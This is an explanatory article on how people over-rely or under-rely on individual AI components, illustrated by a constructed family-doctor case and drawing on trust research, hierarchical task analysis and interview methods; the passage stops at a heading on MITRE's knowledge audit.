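# Mapping where users over-rely or under-rely on AI components in their tasks

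## What reliance on an AI component is, and how it goes wrong

People rarely hand a whole job to an artificial intelligence (AI) product. They usually use it at several points in the job, for a different function at each, and each time they decide how far to follow its output. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, call this behaviour reliance. It can go wrong when people accept an AI output that is wrong (over-reliance) or reject or ignore one that is right (under-reliance). Because a product's functions differ in quality and in how easily a person can check them, the same person can over-rely on one function and under-rely on another within a few minutes.

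In a constructed example, a family doctor answers messages that patients send through a clinic's website. Her software has three AI components. A component is a single AI function, considered separately from the whole product. An urgency flag marks messages that should not wait. A summary condenses the patient's record. A draft reply appears under each message, which the doctor can send, edit or discard.

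### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work starts from, distinguishes trust from reliance, two words people use interchangeably in everyday speech. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's subsequent behavior.

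Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. Operators may trust the automation and mean to use it, for example, but lack the time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. The doctor may think well of the summary but skip it because it loads slowly. She may also doubt the drafts but send them anyway at seven in the evening with forty messages left. Self-confidence matters too. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of studies of user trust, cites a 1994 experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

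Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Visser and colleagues point out that it influences trust but does not determine it. People often trust a poor model, and some will distrust an excellent one.

How closely people's reliance on automation follows their trust in it is less certain than the textbook account suggests. Muir and Moray's much-cited 1996 study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that people used automation they trusted and avoided automation they didn't. FORRT's entry on the study, in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, from 2021, and records it as failed, with data patterns inconsistent with the original. One failed replication doesn't disprove the link, but it is a good reason not to infer a person's reliance from their trust score.

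### The four outcomes

When a person sees an AI output while making a decision, the output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The doctor accepts the output | The doctor rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Correct acceptance: she answers a rightly flagged message at once | Under-reliance: she leaves a rightly flagged message in the ordinary queue |
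| The output is wrong | Over-reliance: she sends a draft that gives the wrong dose | Correct rejection: she spots the dose and rewrites the draft |

Appropriate reliance means telling right outputs from wrong ones and acting on the difference, so that decisions fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. This is harder than raising or lowering people's trust in AI. If the doctor simply becomes more willing to go along with the software, she will accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones. Visser and colleagues make this criticism of much of the research on explainable AI (methods that show users why a model produced its output), which has tended to treat higher trust as success. They note that a general drop in trust would reduce over-reliance, but it would reduce reliance on right outputs too. The person needs to hold back "if, and only if, it would be wrong to rely", which requires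 being able to find reasons against a particular output.

For the same reason, Visser and colleagues propose treating distrust as a separate dimension instead of the low end of trust. A doctor could then have both high trust and high distrust, using the drafts freely while watching for the errors they tend to contain. The idea is attractive, though they concede that few empirical studies have tested it.

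The four cells simplify how people rely on a component. A draft can be right in three sentences and wrong in the fourth, and the doctor can keep the three. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often graded, but treat it as all-or-nothing to keep the discussion manageable. A missing flag also counts as an output. If no flag appears on a message about chest pain and the doctor therefore leaves it until evening, she has accepted wrong advice, even though the screen showed her nothing to accept. Accepting everything from a component that is nearly always right may be sensible where checking takes a lot of effort and errors do little harm, even though the doctor isn't distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones.

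### From calibration to specificity

The vocabulary for these errors is decades older than current AI. In 1987 the human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines develops. Her aim was to calibrate users' trust in decision aids, which were computer programs that recommended a diagnosis or a course of action. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of trust in automated driving, credit Muir with the ideal of an exact match and add that people who reach it use the machine neither too much nor too little. But use doesn't depend only on trust, since a doctor whose trust is perfectly calibrated can still send a bad AI draft because she is exhausted.

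An early experiment showed that people's attitude to a system can change without much change in their behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) cites Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 report that information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

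Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors their standard names in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly because of false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and they argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. So a misplaced click by the doctor may result from someone else's decision about what to automate. Their terms describe a person's habits in using a machine, often one that can be switched off. Over-reliance and under-reliance, as defined above, apply to a single output, which suits AI components that are always on and that people use or ignore case by case.

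Lee and See then described three ways trust can fail to match a system's capability. Poor calibration means that trust is too high or too low for what the system can do. Poor resolution means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. For example, an update might raise the share of correct drafts from half to nine in ten while the doctor's trust in them rises only slightly. Poor specificity means that trust attaches only weakly to particular parts or aspects of the system.

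The specificity of trust can be functional or temporal. When functional specificity is high, a person's trust reflects the capability of each function or mode, and when it is low, trust reflects the capability of the entire system. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust changes over time and across situations. The drafts may be good for sick notes but poor for questions about medication, and a doctor whose trust has high temporal specificity becomes warier when a medication question arrives. To do that, she needs information about the case at hand. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) attributes part of the trouble with decision aids to operators who know only the system's overall reliability and so cannot decide case by case whether to follow its advice.

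### Right on average, wrong at every part

Functional specificity is the reason to study components separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the doctor's three components produces 100 outputs over some weeks, counting only the flags that appear, and that she rates her trust in each component from 0 to 100.

| Component | Right outputs | Her trust | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
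|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency flag | 90 | 60 | 55 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Record summary | 80 | 85 | 72 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Draft reply | 70 | 95 | 68 | 2 | 27 | 3 |
| All three | 80 (average) | 80 (average) | 195 | 45 | 45 | 15 |

Her average trust is 80 and the software is right 80% of the time. If she answers 80 when surveyed about how much she trusts "the assistant", the clinic will conclude that her trust is well calibrated. The clinic would be further reassured by the usage log, since she accepts 240 of the 300 outputs and exactly 240 are right. Yet she makes the wrong call 90 times, because the wrong outputs she accepts and the right ones she rejects cancel out in the totals. As a result, 35 patients with urgent messages wait in the ordinary queue, and 27 patients receive a faulty reply.

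Over-reliance and under-reliance also call for opposite remedies. Training staff to trust the AI more might rescue some of the flagged messages, but it would probably also send out more bad drafts. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would tend to reduce the number of bad drafts sent but cause staff to miss more flagged messages.

The example puts trust and accuracy on one scale, which no questionnaire really does, and it assumes that an overall rating is the average of the ratings of the parts. A person's actual overall rating could be almost anything. Lee and See report that there seems to be no reliable relationship between global and specific trust. Their remark is based on research about trust among people, where trust in a supervisor and trust in the organisation depend on different things, so applying it to software is an analogy.

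Studies of automation with several parts give more direct but mixed evidence. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews these studies and distinguishes component-specific trust, where a failure in one part changes trust in that part only, from system-wide trust, where it changes trust in the other parts too. In Lee and Moray's experiments of the early 1990s, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed, and trust in one could change independently of trust in the rest. Most later studies, including some with aircraft gauges and drones, found that one unreliable aid lowered trust in reliable ones. Separate performance feedback for each component reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Giving four drones different colours, wing shapes and sizes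 did not produce component-specific trust either.

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for every room, and the other half had a different assistant in each room, with its own name and voice. All rooms worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time. Trust in the living room fell by more than 20 points in both groups. Trust in the other rooms stayed the same among students with four assistants but rose from about 46 to about 65 among those with one, although nothing about those rooms had changed.

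Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust, since one part's failures had changed opinions of the rest. They also consider that people may have been belatedly learning how good the other rooms were. This reading has some support, because those rooms were 100% reliable and the higher ratings were closer to the truth. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often people used the automation, and both groups used the living-room assistant less after it began to fail. The participants were undergraduates adjusting lamps for under an hour, with no time pressure and no penalty for mistakes, so the result may not carry over to a busy clinic. But it suggests that a design change can alter what people report about components without much changing how they use them.

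For the doctor, spillover would mean that irritation with the flag affects her view of the summary, or that a weak flag makes the drafts look better than they are. Asking about each component separately is therefore better than asking one overall question, but still not enough.

### What task analysis adds

Task analysis is a family of methods for describing what people do in their work, in what order and to what end. An analyst watches the doctor, talks to her and writes down the steps from opening the inbox to sending the reply, including the points where an AI output meets a decision of hers. A trust questionnaire measures an attitude, usually towards a product, whereas the task description shows which decision the output feeds, what accepting it involves (a click, a glance, or doing nothing), what else the doctor has at hand to check it against, and who bears the consequences if she is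 wrong. It also reveals reliance that the doctor would never report, such as the habit of working through flagged messages first and reading the rest only if time remains. With the steps written down, the analyst can ask about a particular moment rather than about trust in the assistant, for instance what the doctor did the last time the flag marked a message that looked routine to her.

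## Breaking the work into tasks and marking where AI enters

To find out where the doctor relies on her software, an analyst needs a list of her actions detailed enough to separate noticing a flag from acting on it. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) produces this list by dividing a goal into subgoals and steps. John Annett and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s to train operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Automation had made this work less physical and more mental, so time-and-motion studies no longer described it well. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) reports more than 30 years of continuous use, including for interface design, dividing work between people and machines, and predicting errors.

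### Goals, plans and the rule for stopping

*Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) begins with goals because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes, so a list of actions alone can mislead. A goal is a state of affairs that someone can check. The doctor's goal might be that every patient who wrote today has safe advice in time. The clinic's manager might prefer an empty inbox by six o'clock, and sending faulty drafts quickly would meet that goal. Annett therefore has the analyst first agree on the goal with everyone concerned, by asking what evidence would show that the doctor has reached it and what happens if she doesn't.

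The unit of analysis is the operation, which has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. Annett thinks analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback. The doctor's inbox has such a problem, because a reply with the wrong dose disappears from her list after she sends it, just as a correct one does. She learns of the error only if the patient writes back or comes to harm.

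Each group of operations needs a plan, a rule for when to do each operation. Many plans are fixed sequences. Others depend on a condition (if the message mentions a medicine, open the full record), and some require a person to do two things at once. Conditional plans matter most for studying reliance because they often include the doctor's decision about whether to look beyond the AI output.

The procedure is a loop. In Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty's *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart* (2013), the analyst states the goal, lists the operations under it, writes the plan and checks whether the result is an adequate description. The analyst then decides, for each operation in turn, whether to divide it further. Annett adds a logical check that the operations under a goal do not overlap and together cover all of it.

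An analyst could keep dividing a task down to the movement of a finger on a mouse. Annett and Duncan proposed a stopping rule in 1967. The analyst stops dividing an operation when *p* × *c* is acceptably low, where *p* is the probability that the person fails at the operation and *c* measures how serious that failure would be. Analysts often have to estimate both numbers.

The doctor's check of the draft replies shows how the rule works. In the invented figures used earlier, she sent 27 faulty drafts out of every 100 she received. Suppose each faulty draft has one kind of fault, the clinic scores cost from 0 to 100, and it accepts a product of 0.5 or less.

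| Fault in the draft she sends | Drafts per 100 | Cost | *p* × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the question goes unanswered | 17 | 2 | 0.34 |
| A fact about the patient is out of date | 6 | 5 | 0.30 |
| A medicine or dose is wrong | 4 | 60 | 2.40 |
| Any of these | 27 | about 11 on average | 3.04 |

"Check the draft" scores 3.04, so the analyst divides it into a check for each fault. Two of the new steps fall under the limit and need no more detail. The analyst keeps dividing the check of medicines and doses, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the total even though it involves the fewest drafts.

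A weakness of the rule is that splitting a step lowers the score of each piece without making anyone safer. The two minor faults pass separately at 0.34 and 0.30, but a single step that covered both would score 0.64 and fail. An analyst who wants to finish early can always split steps further. Annett's other ground for stopping, that the analyst has found the source of the error and can propose a plausible remedy, partly guards against this.

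### The doctor's messages, step by step

Annett numbers the overall goal 0, its main parts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds a digit at each further level. The numbers identify steps but do not always give their order, which the plans specify. The breakdown below describes the doctor's work with the software in place.

| No. | Goal or step | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | **Give every patient who has written safe advice in time** | Do 1, then 2 to 6 for the chosen message; repeat until no messages remain |
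| **1** | **Choose which message to open** | 1.1; then 1.2 if time allows; then 1.3 |
| 1.1 | Look for urgency flags | |
| 1.2 | Skim unflagged messages for anything that cannot wait | |
| 1.3 | Open a message | |
| **2** | **Understand what the patient needs** | 2.1, then 2.2; if a written reply will not do, telephone the patient and go to 6 |
| 2.1 | Read the message | |
| 2.2 | Judge whether a written reply will do | |
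| **3** | **Find the relevant history** | 3.1; then 3.2 if the message concerns a medicine, a test result or a new symptom |
| 3.1 | Read the record summary | |
| 3.2 | Open the full record | |
| **4** | **Settle on the advice** | 4.1, then 4.2 |
| 4.1 | Weigh the message against the history | |
| 4.2 | Choose the advice and any prescription, test or appointment | |
| **5** | **Send a reply that gives the advice** | 5.1; if the draft is usable, 5.2; if it is unusable or has a fault, 5.3; then 5.4 |
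| 5.1 | Read the draft reply | |
| 5.2 | Check the draft | 5.2.1 to 5.2.3 in any order |
| 5.2.1 | Check that it answers the question | |
| 5.2.2 | Check the facts about the patient | |
| 5.2.3 | Check medicines and doses | For each medicine named, 5.2.3.1, then 5.2.3.2 |
| 5.2.3.1 | Find the medicine on the patient's current list | |
| 5.2.3.2 | Compare the dose and how often the patient takes it | |
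| 5.3 | Edit the draft or write a new reply | |
| 5.4 | Send the reply | |
| **6** | **Complete the follow-up** | 6.1 if the advice calls for it; then 6.2 |
| 6.1 | Order the prescription, test or appointment | |
| 6.2 | Mark the message as dealt with | |

Under the stopping rule, the analyst breaks a task down further only where failure would have serious consequences, so some parts have more levels than others. Some large organisations fix the number of levels in advance, but Annett objects that this produces too much detail in some parts of a task and too little in others.

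The analyst should get the plans from more than one source. The doctor may sincerely describe the plan for step 3 as it stands in the table, while an observer sees her open the full record for only one medication question in five. That gap already suggests reliance on the summary. People may also not know which cues they use. Annett recalls skilled operators who couldn't name the cues behind an important decision. An experiment that blocked some sources of information showed that they were unconsciously using the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product.

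### Four stages and a scale of levels

With the list finished, the analyst goes down it and asks at each step whether an AI output reaches the doctor there. A step where one does is a contact point. It then helps to know what sort of work the component does at that point, and the usual scheme for this comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide automation into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information:

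- Information acquisition: gathering and filtering, as when an alarm draws attention to an abnormal reading.
- Information analysis: combining information into an assessment, such as a diagnosis.
- Decision selection: choosing or recommending an action, such as a treatment.
- Action implementation: carrying the action out, as an automatic infusion pump does.

Within each stage, automation can do more or less of the work. The scale researchers usually cite has ten levels and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything. One level up, the computer offers a full set of options. At a much higher level, it acts unless the person vetoes the action, and at the top it acts on its own. The level can differ between stages, so a system may make a diagnosis fully automatically, and a doctor may then choose the treatment unaided.

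The doctor's components each span more than one stage. The flag draws attention, which is acquisition, but it rests on an assessment of urgency, which is analysis. If the clinic set the software to sort the inbox by urgency, the flag would also select which message she opens next. The draft proposes what to advise and also puts the advice into words, and these two jobs are easy to confuse.

| Step | AI output she meets | What accepting it consists of | What she can check it against | Main stage |
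|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | A flag | Opening that message first | The message | Analysis |
| 1.2 | No flag | Leaving the message until later | The message, if she skims it | Analysis |
| 2.1 | The draft, visible below the message | Reading the message with an answer already in view | Her own reading, if she forms one first | Decision selection |
| 3.1 | The summary | Leaving the full record closed | The full record | Acquisition and analysis |
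| 4.2 | The advice in the draft | Adopting that advice | The record and her own judgement | Decision selection |
| 5.1 to 5.4 | The wording and details of the draft | Sending it unchanged | The record and the message | Action implementation |

The draft enters earlier than the task breakdown suggests. She has no reason to read it until step 5, but the screen shows it under the message, so it can influence her from step 2 onwards. If she has already seen the draft, she may do no more in step 4 than agree with it. An analyst who marked the draft only at the step where she sends it would look for reliance after she had made the decision.

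The remaining steps produce no AI output, but some use output from earlier steps. At 6.1, the doctor may order a prescription at the dose given in the draft message, which would send any error in that dose to the pharmacy as an instruction. For this reason, it helps to trace each output forward to the last step that uses it.

Levels show how a small change in settings can alter a contact point. The doctor currently has to click to send a draft. If the software instead sent each draft after an hour unless she objected, the text and its error rate would stay the same, but she would accept drafts by doing nothing.

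The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force and others, describes a long dispute over such scales. Critics call them unscientific and say they fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that levels can change over time and that designers must decide in any case how much to automate. The scale is adequate for marking contact points, which requires only a description of what the doctor must do to accept or stop an output, but using it to predict how well she will perform is more ambitious.

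### From helping her understand to telling her what to do

The best-known attempt at prediction is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch led in 2014. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes and defends it. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when automation moves to a later stage or a higher level. The lumberjack effect is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

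The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. Across the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, it improved as the degree of automation rose (average tau of +0.51). Across the nine that measured performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, it got worse as the degree of automation rose (−0.34).

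The researchers then examined the six experiments in which automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They suggest that people who choose actions themselves maintain a better understanding of the situation, which helps them when the automation stops.

The −0.90 correlation rests on little evidence because, judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. If the drafts stopped arriving, the doctor would notice at once and write her own replies, perhaps slowly, but her usual problem is a draft that arrives on time, reads well and is wrong. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as one sign of lost situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on. The correlation for situation awareness was weaker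 (−0.29). Of the 11 experiments, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

The lumberjack effect also may not hold outside the laboratory. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students. Jamieson and Skraaning are wary of using such data to predict performance in reasonably complex systems, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. In a study they reported in 2019, trained crews in a simulated nuclear plant ran procedures by hand or with one of three levels of automation. They found no support for the effect.

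Wickens and colleagues answer that a plant valve failed in that study while the automated help kept working, so the crews never faced the kind of failure the effect is about. They add that the study did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews, and that the operators' ratings fitted the prediction. These objections are fair, and the one about the valve is serious, but they show only that the study was a poor test. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they leave open whether the effect applies there.

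In the doctor's case, this evidence is enough to decide where to look first, but too weak to measure how much she over-relies on AI. It supports looking closely at steps 2.1 and 4.2, where a component that otherwise helps her understand the case begins to recommend what to do. The National Academies review similarly concludes that AI that improves people's understanding of a situation is the least likely to leave them unable to cope when it fails, and AI that takes over a whole function is the most likely. It also lists a gap in research on how people manage several AI systems that work at different levels of automation, as the doctor does all day.

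### Where the software guesses

So far the breakdown has covered the doctor's steps. The software has its own steps, and she sees only their results. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, Victor Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, describes a way to chart them called a Decision Node Audit. The audit is meant to find the points where a system stops following fixed rules and makes a choice based on probability.

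The audit team must include the engineers who built the system, since designers can't see its logic from the screen. Together they draw every step from the user's first action to the final result. They look for steps where the system compares options with no perfect match, ask whether it uses a confidence score there, and work out exactly what it compares. The team then writes a plain interface message for each of these steps, replaces vague ones such as "Reviewing contracts", and tests whether users understand and trust the new wording.

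Yocco gives the example of a tool for lawyers that converts a PDF into text by following rules but has to guess which paragraph is the liability clause. Every firm words the clause differently, so the tool scores how closely each paragraph resembles known examples. The screen should therefore present the highlighted paragraph as a possible match.

A similar audit of the doctor's software might find that it uses a rule to fetch the record by patient number. It then estimates how urgent the message is and shows a flag if the estimate passes a cut-off that someone chose. If the cut-off is 0.80, messages that score 0.79 and 0.05 look the same to the doctor because neither has a flag. The software also estimates which parts of a long record belong in the summary. If it leaves out an allergy, she sees nothing that would prompt her to look for one.

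Comparing the two charts is useful because their steps don't all match. Where a guess by the software feeds directly into a step the doctor takes, the analyst can study that point of contact. A guess with no matching step on the doctor's side, like the selection of facts for the summary, is more troubling. She can't accept or reject a choice she doesn't know the software made, and watching her work wouldn't reveal it. She may also check some steps carefully even though the software follows a reliable rule there, and that effort is probably wasted.

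The evidence for the audit comes from a practitioner's account of cases, with no controlled test. In one case, an insurer that Yocco calls Meridian used an AI agent to assess accident claims while showing users the message "Calculating Claim Status". The audit found three main steps based on probability, and the team replaced the message with specific ones about the damage photographs, the police report and the policy. The wait was just as long, but Yocco reports that users' confidence returned. In another case, the team behind a contract-review tool made a similar change with a similar result.

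Greater confidence doesn't indicate better reliance, but the mapping half of the audit doesn't depend on greater confidence and is worth using on its own. Analysts should allow for two complications. A rule can produce a wrong output from bad data, such as an outdated medication list. And when a language model writes a whole draft, almost every sentence is an estimate, often without a usable confidence score, so analysts searching for scores could miss the component with the most guesses. Yocco also sorts the points by their impact and how easily the user can undo them, which is relevant to ranking them.

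### Scanning the breakdown for work that AI could do

HTA can also help decide which steps to give to AI. In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) study control rooms, where they think people end up approving suggestions they can't understand. They propose using many small AI agents instead of one large one, each with a purpose and way of working that a person can easily follow. They call these agents primitives, a term from Wahde and Virgolin. The person sets the strategy and priorities and directs the primitives.

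To find suitable work for a primitive, Dettling and colleagues interview or observe people, build an HTA and scan it from the bottom up. They rate each subtask low, medium or high on indicators under three criteria. Clarity of purpose means a person can see at once what the subtask is for. Process transparency means a person can follow how the result came about without understanding the internals of the AI. Granularity means the subtask is complete in itself, combines well with others and isn't so small that people would have to manage too many of them. The analyst keeps moving up a level until a subtask rates high on all three criteria.

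Their examples come from railway dispatching during disruptions. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate because it bundles several actions and trade-offs. "Identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place and time is better because the inputs are known and the rule is easy to state: include every train whose planned route crosses that stretch of track in that period.

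Step 5.2.3.1 of the doctor's breakdown rates well on the criteria. A component that looked up each medicine from a draft in the patient's current list would have an obvious purpose and a result she could confirm at a glance. Writing the whole reply would rate badly because it mixes choosing advice with recalling facts and finding words. The ratings can also give a rough warning about components already in use. Where process transparency is low, the doctor will probably struggle to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

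Nobody has yet shown that the method works. Dettling and colleagues say they have neither built nor evaluated the primitives, and plan to test performance and acceptance later. Scanning upward to a larger subtask helps when a subtask is too small to make sense alone, but if the smallest subtask is already opaque, the larger one that contains it is unlikely to be clearer. The analyst would then have to divide the work differently.

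### What a breakdown leaves out

The quality of an HTA depends heavily on the analyst. Annett cites a survey by Ainsworth and Marshall in which only half of the task analyses stated a stopping rule, and the most insightful came from the analysts with the most human-factors experience. In another study, students with some training had trouble building an adequate hierarchy for making a cup of tea or painting a door. Annett adds that analysts rarely, if ever, report tests of whether their recommendations worked. Two competent analysts could divide the doctor's work differently and so mark different contact points.

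This method also tends to produce an orderly version of the job that leaves out workarounds. People don't mention these because they no longer notice them or suspect that they break a rule. The doctor might search the inbox for "chest" and "breath" every morning because she doesn't trust the flag, or a receptionist might telephone her about worrying messages before she logs in. Either habit changes the consequences of a missed flag, and neither appears in the table above. An analyst who saw only that she ignores flags would record under-reliance and miss the search she uses instead.

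HTA only partly covers parallel work. It has a type of plan for operations that a person must carry out together, but only for work within the task under study. Outside that task, the doctor also answers the telephone, signs forms and sees patients between messages. The National Academies review describes how automation both allows and encourages people to turn their attention to other tasks, which makes them less likely to oversee it. The doctor may spend two minutes on step 5.2 on a quiet afternoon and four seconds on it between appointments, but the breakdown shows both as the same step.

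An analyst can also miss the work that AI creates. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do and can impose new demands for coordination. The National Academies review notes that AI that carries out tasks to a person's specification may need extra monitoring. Usability BoK, an online guide to usability methods, says that HTA concentrates on existing tasks. If the clinic had drawn up its breakdown before buying the software, it would have left out steps 1.1, 3.1, 5.1 and all of 5.2, because there were no flags to notice or drafts to check. The doctor catches or misses wrong outputs in those steps.

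A practical approach is to draw the breakdown twice, with the software and without it, and compare the two. The comparison shows the checking that the clinic has added to the doctor's day, often without allowing time for it. It also shows the steps that the software has removed. Before the software, she wrote each reply herself and had to recall or look up the dose to type it, but now she can send a dose without doing either.

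## Interviewing users about judgement and past incidents

The task breakdown records that the doctor reads a draft reply, checks it and sends it, but not what convinces her that the draft is safe. One doctor might look only for the right medicine name, another might compare every dose with the record, and a third might trust any draft that sounds like her own writing. An analyst would enter the same steps for all three, although each doctor would miss different errors.

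Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for studying this hidden part of the work. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes how analysts use CTA to identify the critical decisions people make and the cues, strategies, goals and difficulties behind them. HTA gives the interviewer a list of moments to ask about. Two interview methods are especially useful for studying reliance. The Critical Decision Method examines one case in depth, and the Critical Incident Technique gathers and compares many cases.

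### Taking one case apart

In the Critical Decision Method, which Gary Klein and colleagues described in 1989, the interviewer asks an experienced person about a real incident, usually a difficult or uncommon one, that required their expertise. This works better than asking a general question because people speaking in general terms tend to give the official version of their work.

Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, used the method with police call handlers. They first asked about the handler's role and everyday tasks, then had the handler describe one call from start to finish. They identified the points in the call where the handler had made a decision. For each decision, they discussed what thinking and expertise it took, how the handler dealt with uncertainty, what was difficult and what the handler did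 next. Reviewing one incident in full can take an hour, so McDermott and colleagues offer a short version for interviewers who only need examples.

Suppose the doctor chooses a message about blood-pressure tablets, where she rewrote the draft because the dose was wrong. The analyst might ask:

- What did you think the patient needed before you read the draft?
- What did you look at first in the draft?
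- What made you open the full record?
- What else could you have done at that point?
- What might a doctor in her first week have missed?
- If the draft had given a more usual dose, would you still have opened the record?

The doctor may answer that she opened the record only because the dose looked high for a woman of 80. Her check therefore works on doses that look implausible, but it would miss a dose that looks ordinary and that a specialist changed last month. The analyst has learned which faulty drafts the doctor is likely to send by asking about a case the doctor handled well.

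### Gathering many incidents

The psychologist John Flanagan published the Critical Incident Technique in 1954 as a structured way to collect accounts of past events and use them to solve practical problems. In *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) adapted the technique to interview eight people who used AI in defence and intelligence, aviation or healthcare. Each interview covered one incident and took 30 to 45 minutes.

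The interviewer first asks the person to think of an AI tool they really trust or don't trust, and an event that made them gain or lose that trust. The questions then follow three phases.

| Phase | What the interviewer asks about |
|---|---|
| Background | A name for the AI in three words or fewer; the person's training; the tasks the AI performs, how often, and how serious a failure would be |
| Incident | What happened; whether it was clear why the AI did what it did; how the person's behaviour changed; their trust before and after |
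| Afterwards | Their trust now; what they wish they had known; what it would take to move their trust to the opposite extreme |

Interviewers spend most of the time on the user's account of the incident. Users also rate their trust in the AI from 0, assuming everything it does is wrong, to 10, assuming everything it does is right. Neither extreme is appropriate for a component that is right 70% of the time.

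For a study of reliance, the most useful question is how the person's behaviour changed. The doctor might say that a draft once used the wrong weight for a child, and that she has checked every draft about a child since. The interviewer would then ask what she does with drafts about adults. Asking for a short name also helps when a product has several components. If the doctor calls it "the assistant", the interviewer can ask which part she means, then repeat the questions for the other two.

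### Incidents from intelligence work

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, used the technique to study people who collect, process, analyse and pass on intelligence. Participants came from various intelligence disciplines and organisations across the US military and intelligence community. They described 30 incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system, one each except for one person who described two. The researchers looked for factors that earlier studies had linked to trust.

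The most prominent factors were explainability (whether people could understand what the AI was doing and why) and the AI's performance. Most incidents involved two or more factors, so an analyst should avoid assigning each one a single cause. If the doctor stopped trusting the flag both because it marked routine messages and because it gave no reason, adding reasons may not restore her trust.

Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI*, an early report from the study, covers nine naval incidents, four in which people gained trust and five in which they lost it. Explainability was a factor in eight of the nine, including all five losses, and usefulness was a factor in six. Errors or false alarms were a factor in three of the losses but none of the gains. Dorton and Harper suggest that people may experience an absence of errors as usefulness or reliability. Nine incidents are too few for firm comparisons,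 but the difference is plausible because a mistake is more likely to stand out as an incident than a long run of correct outputs.

Two of the naval stories describe reliance as well as trust. In one, a signals-intelligence collector knew an AI tool's strengths and weaknesses well enough to rely on it for tips about where to look and to compensate for its poor classification of what it found. In Lee and See's terms, the collector's trust had high functional specificity. In the other, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft that software had identified, not knowing that the software labelled each contact as the most dangerous type it could not rule out. The officer who received the report nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the aircraft could not be there. The sailor's section took nearly half the deployment to regain the officer's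 trust.

The sailor had accepted a wrong output, and the error came to light because someone else knew better. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022), a further analysis of the 30 incidents, identifies 27 instances in which other people's dealings with an AI changed a participant's trust in it. Seventeen of these occurred before the participant used the system, and concerned who had helped to design it or who had prepared its data. In two instances, participants lost trust because colleagues had come to depend on the AI and could no longer recognise its errors.

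These two instances suggest that people may notice over-reliance more easily in a colleague than in themselves. At the clinic, an analyst should also interview the pharmacist who queries the doctor's prescriptions, the receptionist who takes calls from confused patients and the partner who covers the doctor's inbox when she is away. They see some of the faulty replies that she believes were fine. But they may blame the software for mistakes she would have made without it, so the analyst still needs to look at the messages.

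### MITRE's knowledge audit

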